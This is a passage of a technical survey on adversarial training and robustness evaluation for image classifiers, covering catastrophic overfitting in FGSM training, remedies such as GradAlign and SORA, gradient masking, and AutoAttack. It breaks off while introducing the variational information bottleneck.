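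Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse in ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. For about the first 22 epochs, FGSM seemed an adequate substitute for PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

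Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse either. Over five runs, FGSM-trained networks averaged 85.2% on clean pictures at the end of training, compared with 81.9% for networks trained on ten-step PGD. Under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts, the FGSM-trained networks scored 0.02% and the PGD-trained networks 50.0%. The word "overfitting" is also a little misleading, because the collapsed networks are as vulnerable on their training pictures as on new ones. Robustness does differ between training and test pictures in robust overfitting, a separate problem in which robustness on test pictures declines gradually during long training.

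As with label leaking, accuracy under FGSM is about as high as clean accuracy, but here using the predicted label in the attack instead of the true one would not reveal the problem. The two versions of FGSM are identical for pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy is near 85% and accuracy under FGSM is 86.7%, so the network must classify at least about 70% of the test pictures correctly both before and after the attack. It would also classify all of these correctly under the predicted-label version.

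To explain the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the loss gradient changes inside the budget. FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box of allowed pictures. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average over pictures x and random changes η of

cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

where each entry of η is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. It equals 1 when the loss is linear inside the box and is close to 0 when the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. In the collapsing network it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations separated at the same time.

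While the loss is nearly linear, lowering it at the point FGSM reaches also lowers it across the rest of the box. But training evaluates the loss only at that point. It can therefore reduce the loss there by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean picture leads FGSM to a point where the loss is low, leaving the rest of the box unprotected.

Later measurements fit this account. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, and it closely resembles what Kurakin and colleagues had seen with fixed budgets ten years earlier. It also suggests running FGSM at several budgets below the nominal one as a check that takes little compute. If accuracy is lower at a smaller budget than at a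 larger one, the result at the larger budget must be too high, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

### One filter is enough

The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a budget of 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, followed by a ReLU and one linear layer. Each filter has a 3 by 3 grid of weights for each colour, and the network applies it at every position in the picture.

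Around epoch 6, gradient alignment and accuracy under PGD fell together. One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. Such a filter responds weakly to smooth areas and strongly to pixel-level noise. The weights in this filter and those leading out of it kept growing, unlike those of the other three. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

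The ReLU explains this, because it lets the gradient through only at positions where the filter's output is positive. On a clean picture, the Laplace-like filter's output was negative almost everywhere, so the ReLU blocked the gradient at nearly all positions. Adding faint random noise made the output positive at nearly half of them. The gradients before and after the noise therefore came from largely different positions.

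For a network with one filter and non-overlapping patches, the alignment has a simple formula. If every position has the same outgoing weight, it becomes

(positions on in both pictures) / √(positions on in the first × positions on in the second)

Suppose there are 100 positions. The clean picture switches on 2 of them and the noisy picture switches on 50, including 1 of the same 2. The alignment is then 1/√(2 × 50) = 0.1. For an ordinary filter that switches on the same 50 positions in both pictures, the alignment is 1.

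The distortion develops during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a wide single-layer network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any budget, and much closer to 1 at small budgets. ResNet-18 started at 0.85. FGSM therefore approximates the worst case well early in training. The researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks, so the small network shows how a single feature can cause the failure, but not that one usually does.

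### Why a random start helps only so far

Wong and colleagues' own remedy was to begin from a random point in the box. The method draws η uniformly from the box, computes the gradient at x + η, takes a step of size α, and clips the total change back to the budget:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)), −ε, ε)

"Fast is better than free" recommended a step size α of 1.25ε, where ε is the maximum perturbation. At ε = 8/255, this was enough to prevent robustness to PGD from collapsing during training on CIFAR-10, and the resulting networks had 45.1% accuracy under PGD in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests.

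Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, which puts the attacked picture at a corner of the box. The random start also produces points inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by modifying ten-step PGD training to use only corners as well. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, against 50.5% for the usual version, so training does not need points from inside the box.

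They proposed instead that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. The average squared length of δ is

d · (−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

With α = 1.25ε, a random-start perturbation has a typical length of about 0.89 ε√d, compared with ε√d for FGSM. The shorter length keeps the linear approximation more accurate, because the leading error term grows with the square of the length. At ε = 8/255, the random-start perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation with a step of 7/255. A network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with this smaller step and no random start reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for full-size FGSM. All three runs were stopped before any collapse.

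The benefit of the random start runs out because it shortens the perturbation only by a fixed proportion. The perturbation still grows with the budget and eventually becomes too large for the approximation to hold. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 0%.

The perturbation's length can't be the whole explanation, though. Shortening it by 11% should extend the working range from 6/255 to just under 7/255, not to 9/255. Length is even worse at explaining the results of a later method, N-FGSM. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes N-FGSM as using stronger noise and dropping the clipping step. Both changes tend to lengthen the perturbation, yet N-FGSM is more stable than the original random start on CIFAR-10.

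### GradAlign and its cost

Since the collapse coincides with a loss of gradient alignment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps the alignment high. GradAlign minimises the FGSM training loss plus

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y)))

averaged over the training pictures, with a fresh random η for each. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients. It does not make the loss less steep. It makes the loss straighter, so that a single step remains a good guide to the worst case.

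The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with each network trained and attacked at the same budget. The figures are averages over five runs without early stopping, and the attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
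| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At 16/255, GradAlign was the only one-step method that did not collapse. Two-step PGD averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not. A second attack step therefore delays the problem but does not remove it. Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign networks scored 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255. The drop at 8/255 is similar to the drop for other adversarially trained networks, so the penalty does not seem to work by gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but gradients no longer lead to them.

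Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with budgets of 24/255 and 32/255 and again saw no collapse. Accuracy under PGD was 17.1% and 12.9% respectively. These budgets are too large to be useful, and at 32/255 the network labelled only 23.1% of clean pictures correctly.

Penalising the size of the gradient was less reliable than penalising its change of direction. Combined with FGSM training, the size penalty gave 46.7% accuracy at 8/255 but 13.6% at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

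GradAlign's main drawback is that it made training about three times as slow as with plain FGSM. The penalty contains gradients with respect to the pixels, and training has to differentiate it again with respect to the weights. The penalty's strength also needs adjusting to the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255, but they chose these values on the test sets, which may have slightly inflated the results. At 16/255, any value between 0.25 and 4 came close to the best result, while with smaller values some runs collapsed.

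An alternative that takes less compute is to watch accuracy under PGD during training and use the version of the network from just before the collapse. At 16/255, a network trained with a random start and stopped this way reached 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD. Because training ended early, clean accuracy was also often much lower.

On ImageNet, by contrast, plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50 did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and accuracy under PGD was 42.1%, 30.6% and 20.6% respectively. Training with a random start, which is supposed to prevent collapse, did collapse at 6/255 after about three epochs and finished at 0.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance. Even so, the budget at which training becomes unsafe evidently varies between datasets.

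### Newer explanations and warning signs

The 2025 thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* focuses on abnormal adversarial examples, which are training images whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. A few of them appear before the collapse, when the network is only slightly distorted. The thesis proposes a remedy, AAER, that penalises the changes these examples produce.

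*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen label. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes the trigger. This resembles the older account of label leaking, in which the network also responds to the perturbation rather than to the picture.

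*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features it previously shared between classes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and attributes the fall to the weights moving in a direction that the training loss does not reflect.

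These accounts are compatible, since a drift in the weights could change the features, make the loss surface more curved and create the abnormal examples. None of them yet shows which change comes first.

Teymourian and colleagues propose a measure called PertAlign to detect the collapse during training, before it happens. It is the cosine between the gradient used to build the attack and the gradient at the attacked picture. Training already computes nearly all of both gradients, so the measure adds almost no computation. In one run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD. Gradient alignment gave a warning at the same point but needs extra computation.

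### What the remedies cost now

Most current remedies, apart from those that perturb hidden layers, change the starting point, the step size or a penalty on the outputs. Their published results are hard to compare because the networks and training schedules differ. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one program and ran each three times, for 100 epochs per run. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results.

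| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 77.7% | 47.4% | 1,864 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign in about a third of the time. LIET, a 2025 method by Pan, Yao and others, came within half a point of PGD with 37% of the computation. It removes label information during training, which fits the idea that the label in the perturbation is part of the problem.

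Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. It is fair to say they match it, but whether they surpass it depends largely on the baseline. PGD training scored 44.3% without weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights. With weight averaging, PGD had the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, LIET led by 19.9% to 19.8%, which is within the variation between runs.

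GradAlign was the slowest to train. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,573 for the PGD training it was meant to replace, and it was less robust, at 17.9%.

The 37.3% for plain FGSM does not rule out a later collapse, because for every run Pan and Yao kept the version of the network that scored best under ten-step PGD on held-out images. In *RegMix*, Liu and Ojha (2025) report results for both the best and the last version. For FGSM with a random start at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.1% in the best version to 0.0% in the last, while clean accuracy rose from 73.8% to 83.8%.

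Selecting with PGD can also go wrong. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD in Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Under AutoAttack it averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. At least one run must have scored well under PGD but far worse under AutoAttack.

Liu and Ojha's own method penalises differences between the network's outputs for the randomly perturbed picture, the fully attacked picture and the clean one. A network trained this way reached 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and its best and last versions were almost equally robust. But the penalty weights had to change greatly between datasets, with the largest rising from 50 on CIFAR-10 to 1,200 on CIFAR-100.

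A remedy that works on one dataset may fail on another. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, NuAT, which also smooths the outputs, reached 50.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 14.4% on CIFAR-100. Liu and Ojha measured about 11% for it on CIFAR-100. Teymourian and colleagues found a more extreme case in PathMNIST, a set of medical images. N-FGSM and AAER do well on CIFAR-10, but both scored 1.9% there under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255.

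Their own method, SORA, scored 35.5%. It adjusts the size of the attack step to how straight the loss currently is. If g is the gradient at the starting point, p its sign and g′ the gradient at the attacked picture, the method keeps a running average v of pᵀg′/‖g‖₁. This ratio is 1 when the gradient has not changed. The maximum step is then

α* = 0.02 / (1 − v)

with a cap of twice the budget, and each pixel's step is drawn at random between 0 and α*. At 8/255, the cap applies whenever v is above about 0.68. If v falls to 0, the maximum step shrinks to about 5/255. On CIFAR-10 the method used the largest step almost throughout, whereas on PathMNIST it kept adjusting. Without the adjustment, accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

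SORA adds almost no training time, and Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset. They ran the competing methods with the best settings from earlier work, and report that further tuning either failed on PathMNIST or harmed results elsewhere. SORA's advantage over AAER was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet (18.6% to 17.2%). No independent group has yet confirmed the comparison.

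There is less evidence about training at large budgets. The main comparisons in *SORA* and *RegMix* train at 8/255. Liu and Ojha also test at up to 16/255, but they raise the attacker's budget only after training, so their results don't show whether training at the larger budgets would have collapsed. Pan and Yao give no results for larger budgets. GradAlign's runs at 16/255 and above are still the clearest evidence that one-step training can avoid collapse at those budgets, but GradAlign is slow enough to lose most of the speed advantage of using one step.

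## Why surviving a single-step attack is weak evidence

For a CIFAR-10 picture, FGSM normally tests only one of the 2^3,072 corners of the box of allowed pictures. If the attack fails, the network has classified that one corner correctly. This is good evidence about the rest of the box only if the gradient at the original picture reliably predicts the loss throughout the box.

Catastrophic overfitting is one way the gradient becomes unreliable. There are simpler ways, and several arise without anyone intending to mislead the attacker.

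### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples that still exist, so the network can seem robust and yet be as easy to fool as an undefended one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, not for masking that a network learns in training. The paper examined nine defences whose designers argued for white-box robustness without proving it, all from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

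Masking has four main causes. The outputs may be so confident that the gradient rounds to zero, the loss surface may curve inside the box, the network may behave randomly, or some part of it may have no useful derivative.

### Saturated outputs

In the four-pixel network, an image with both top pixels at 0.62 and both bottom pixels at 0.5 has logits of (1.2, 0), so the margin is 1.2 and the correct class has a probability of 0.77. FGSM with a budget of 16/255 darkens the top pixels, brightens the bottom ones and changes the predicted label.

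Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change which is larger, so every picture keeps its label, but the margin rises to 120 and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero. The factor p − e_y in the pixel gradient is then exactly zero, which makes the gradient and its sign zero too. FGSM therefore returns the original picture, and the network appears perfectly robust, even though the altered picture that fooled it before the scaling still does.

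Rounding causes the whole effect. In exact arithmetic, the gradient would be tiny but would keep its signs, so FGSM would work as before. In this network, the gradient becomes zero at a margin of about 17, well below 120, because the probability of the correct class rounds to one.

The same thing happens in published networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examined a CIFAR-10 network in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. An attack of 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, because repeating a step of zero changes nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients and made the attack much more effective. Attacks that do not depend on the scale of the logits lowered accuracy to about 41%.

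### Curved loss surfaces and PGD

Suppose the loss along one direction is 0.1d − d³, where d runs from −1 to 1 and the original picture is at d = 0. The slope there is +0.1, so FGSM steps to d = 1, where the loss is −0.9, below its starting value of 0. (A real cross-entropy loss is never negative, but adding a constant would fix that without changing anything else.) The maximum is 0.9, at d = −1, in the opposite direction.

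Small steps do slightly better than FGSM here. An attack that takes small steps from 0 climbs to d ≈ 0.18, where the slope is zero, and stops with a loss of 0.012. An attack that starts below −0.18 climbs the other way, to the maximum at −1. A starting point drawn uniformly from the whole range has a 41% chance of being below −0.18, so ten random starts would all miss the maximum only about once in 200 attempts.

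PGD adds random starts to the basic iterative method:

1. Choose a random point in the box.
2. From there, take a fixed number of small gradient-sign steps, clipping the picture and recomputing the gradient after each one.
3. Start again from other random points, and count the picture as a failure if any run produces a wrong label.

Recomputing the gradient at each step lets an attack adjust as the slope changes. Random starts help it when the gradient at the original picture is misleading, and make it less likely to get stuck at a minor peak in the loss.

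Croce and Hein describe PGD as the most popular white-box attack of its time and identify several weaknesses in it. The step size is fixed, and a bad choice can make the attack fail. With a step of 0.25 in the example above, a run starting at 0 would alternate between 0 and 0.25 forever. On real networks, they found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and such small steps gave no better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. PGD also usually tries to maximise the cross-entropy loss, which makes it vulnerable to saturation.

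Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. If it does, the shorter attack had not finished. With perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they expect white-box attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, though they cite a case that took a million.

### Randomness and averaged gradients

Some defences make random choices each time the network classifies a picture. An attacker therefore computes the gradient on one random version of the network, but a different version classifies the altered picture. Stochastic activation pruning, one of the ICLR defences, randomly sets some hidden activations to zero. Its designers tested it only against a single-step gradient attack.

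The remedy is to attack the average loss over the randomness. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws r₁, …, r_k:

g = (1/k) · (∇ₓL(x, y; r₁) + … + ∇ₓL(x, y; r_k))

This technique is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Suppose one pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across draws. If the variation is roughly normal, a single draw gives the wrong sign 37% of the time. The average of 25 draws has a standard deviation of 0.06 and gives the wrong sign about 5% of the time. If every pixel behaved like this, an FGSM step built on one draw would deliver only about 26% of the intended push, since the wrong signs cancel many of the right ones, while a step built on 25 draws would deliver about 90%.

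*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested stochastic activation pruning with an iterated attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step. It also fixed a numerical fault in the gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

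Another ICLR defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of these random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8% on pictures the network had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over a sample of patterns at each step reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

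An averaged attack can also fail because of a bug in the attacker's code. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the randomness to a single value, because an attack that fails even then is probably faulty.

### Parts with no useful derivative

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually doesn't change the row, so the encoding's derivative is zero almost everywhere. Its designers adopted the linear explanation of adversarial examples and wanted to break the network's linearity.

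An attacker can attack such a defence by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaces each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. If a defence cleans up the picture before classifying it, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing, because its output is close to its input. These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but they are usually accurate enough for it to work.

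With a budget of 0.031, a thermometer-encoded network had 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack and 0% under the substitution. The designers reported 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the substitution cut this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding still classified about half the pictures correctly. The encoding seems to have made adversarial training less effective, because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

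Defences that run a network many times in succession cause a related problem, in which the gradient shrinks or grows out of control as it passes back through the runs. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean pictures step by step, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy under attack to 9% when attackers bypassed the cleaning while computing the gradient.

### AutoAttack

Whoever runs PGD must choose its step size, loss and number of restarts, and the designer of a defence has little incentive to choose settings that make the attack strong. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

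1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss runs for 100 steps and sets its own step size. The first step is twice the budget, the full width of the box. The attack reviews its progress at steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one, as momentum.
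2. Targeted Auto-PGD climbs a different loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This loss does not change when all the logits grow by the same factor, which protects it against saturation.
3. The targeted version of FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again for nine classes. It uses the gradients of the logits and can work on some networks that mask the gradient of the loss.
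4. Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It searches at random for changes to square patches, using up to 5,000 queries to the network, so it can succeed where every gradient is useless.

In the cubic example, Auto-PGD's large first step helps it. Starting at 0, the attack moves to 1, then to −0.25, and then to the true maximum at −1.

The loss in the second attack is a variant of the difference of logits ratio:

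DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_r is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the logits are 3, 1.8 and 0 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −1.2/3 = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −120/300, which is still −0.4. The targeted version replaces z_r with the logit of the chosen class and slightly changes the denominator.

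Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences. The measured robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, the published figure was 0.03 points lower and came from PGD with 180 restarts.

None of AutoAttack's four attacks is reliable alone. One CIFAR-10 network scored 89.5% under the first attack and 0% under the second. Another, with a discontinuous activation function, scored 79.3% under FAB, exactly its clean accuracy, and 40.0% and 32.3% under the two versions of Auto-PGD. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.4%. The four together reduced it to 18.5%, because different attacks succeeded on different pictures. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures, so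 even 18.5% greatly overstated the network's robustness. Croce and Hein therefore describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

For randomised defences, they averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB, which produces images so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the attack fail. All nine randomised networks they tested scored below their published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

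### Warning signs

Stronger attacks should succeed at least as often as weaker ones. When they don't, something is wrong with the stronger attack, and gradient masking is a common reason. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs of it:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the change fail to fool the network on every picture.
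- Random sampling inside the box finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate.

The cubic example shows two of these signs. As the budget grows from 0 to 1, the loss that FGSM reaches rises until the budget is about 0.18 and then falls. About 32% of points drawn at random from the full range have a higher loss than the peak where small steps from 0 get stuck. On unlimited attacks, Carlini and colleagues note that a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey, so no network can beat random guessing at that budget. A graph of accuracy against budget that levels off above random guessing is evidence of a failed attack.

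Their checklist also includes an attack that uses only the final label, transfer attacks from a similar undefended network, and at least 10,000 random perturbations per picture. It recommends comparing attacks picture by picture, since averages can hide cases in which a weak attack succeeded and a strong one failed. Running two nearly identical attacks, such as the basic iterative method and PGD, adds little. FGSM may be part of an evaluation but should never be the only attack, since many defences resist it almost perfectly.

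These signs can reveal masking, but their absence does not rule it out. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the five signs as a test that a defence could pass.

### A defence that passes the checklist

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) offer parametric noise injection as a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. This defence adds random Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations, and during adversarial training it learns the strength of that noise. According to the 2019 paper that proposed it, the defence shows none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation.

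Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without noise in the weights. They attacked both with a budget of 4/255 and five restarts, and averaged 25 gradients per step in the EOT versions. The network without noise gives the same gradient every time, so averaging makes no difference to it.

| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 82.0% |
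| FGSM | 61.7% | 71.2% |
| FGSM with averaged gradients | – | 60.6% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Ten-step PGD with averaged gradients | – | 44.5% |

The noise raises measured robustness by almost 10 points under ordinary FGSM or PGD, but lowers it by more than 6 points under PGD with averaged gradients. A plausible reason for the drop is that the noise also weakened the attacks used in training, much as thermometer encoding did.

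Here PGD passes the first test on the list, because it beats FGSM both with and without averaging. The noise weakens both attacks but leaves PGD the stronger one, so comparing attacks cannot reveal a fault that they all share.

Averaging alone was not always enough either. On DeiT-S, a transformer image classifier, the noise still seemed to help a little under averaged FGSM, raising accuracy from 40.0% to 41.6% at 4/255. Only averaged PGD showed the noise lowering accuracy, from 27.2% to 25.9%. These differences are small, and the averages used only five draws. Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the five tests, so the claim that the defence passes them rests on the original paper. They recommend adding averaged attacks to the checklist but warn that even this may not catch every case.

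### Adaptive attacks

The attacks that exposed these defences all started from an explanation of why the usual attack had failed. Researchers design such an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, and they can use any method the threat model allows. If the logits are saturated, dividing them by 100 may be enough. For the cubic loss, it is enough to run the attack from a few random starting points. Other defences require a new loss, a smooth substitute for one layer or an average over random draws.

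If the designers change the defence in response to an adaptive attack, they need a new adaptive attack, because the old one was built for a different system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. The paper rejects any artificial limit on the attacker's computation. If an attack takes ten seconds on one network and one second on another but succeeds equally often, the first network is no more robust.

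Evaluations that use several attacks should combine the results for each picture, because separate averages don't show whether the attacks fool the network on the same pictures. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on half the test pictures. If they succeed on the same half, robust accuracy is at most 50%, but if they succeed on opposite halves, it is zero.

A weak adaptive attack can overstate a defence's robustness as badly as FGSM. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest trying any new attack on defences known to fail, and on a copy of the network without its defensive parts. If the attack cannot break those, its failure against another defence is not evidence that the defence works.

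Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but a mathematical proof can give a lower limit. For one MNIST network trained with such proofs in mind, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, and the verified lower limit was 93.32%, so the true figure on those test images lies between the two. Few defences have limits this close together. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that proofs usually required networks designed for the purpose, and that the best unproven defences often had far higher estimated robustness. A proof also covers only the images it was computed for.

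### Evaluation practice since 2025

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark, cites its fixed settings and the diversity of its attacks, and runs it on 1,024 validation images at several perturbation budgets. AutoAttack is a sensible default, but because its settings are fixed, it does not adapt to the defence.

Results also depend on the software used to run the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many evaluations use mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs existing implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best available result. Accuracies reported "under PGD" in two papers may therefore come from attacks of quite different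 strength.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could automate adaptive attacks. They gave the agents the papers and code of published defences and measured how often the agents could defeat them. The agents broke most of the simplified versions written for teaching, but only a minority of the original research implementations. The models named on the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may do considerably better.

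Building the benchmark also showed that published claims are hard to check. The researchers could not get most of the defences with public code to run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The results for those defences may still be right, but they are hard to retest. Retesting matters because, by the researchers' count, later work had already shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

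## Compressing the latent code: information bottlenecks and autoencoders

Naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits of information. The features of an ordinary MNIST network hold much more than that, including the slant of the digit, the thickness of its strokes and any faint pattern an attacker has added. If training made the network discard everything it did not need for the label, it might discard the attacker's pattern too. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) tested the best-known regulariser based on this idea, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), against FGSM and a stronger attack. Autoencoders can also limit what the latent space contains, because they have to reconstruct the picture from a short code.

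### A noisy code with a price on information

The information bottleneck dates from 1999, when Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed it as a general principle for choosing a representation. Write c for the latent code of a picture x with label y. The aim is to maximise

I(c; y) − β · I(c; x)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that predicts the label. Alone, it would allow the code to be a copy of the picture, so the second term charges a price β for every bit the code keeps about the picture.

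Mutual information is very hard to compute for images. Alemi and colleagues therefore derived a bound that ordinary training can optimise. Their loss is the average over training pictures of

−log q(y | c) + β · KL(p(c | x) ‖ r(c))

The encoder gives each picture a distribution p(c | x) instead of a single point. For each entry j of the code, it outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, and the network then draws

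c_j = μ_j + σ_j · ξ_j

where ξ_j is fresh Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the randomness comes from ξ_j, which does not depend on the weights, training can still send gradients back through μ_j and σ_j. A linear layer and a softmax turn the sampled code into class probabilities q(y | c), and the first term of the loss is the usual cross-entropy on these.

The second term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it compares the picture's distribution with a fixed prior r(c), in which every entry has mean 0 and variance 1. For independent Gaussian entries it equals

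½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

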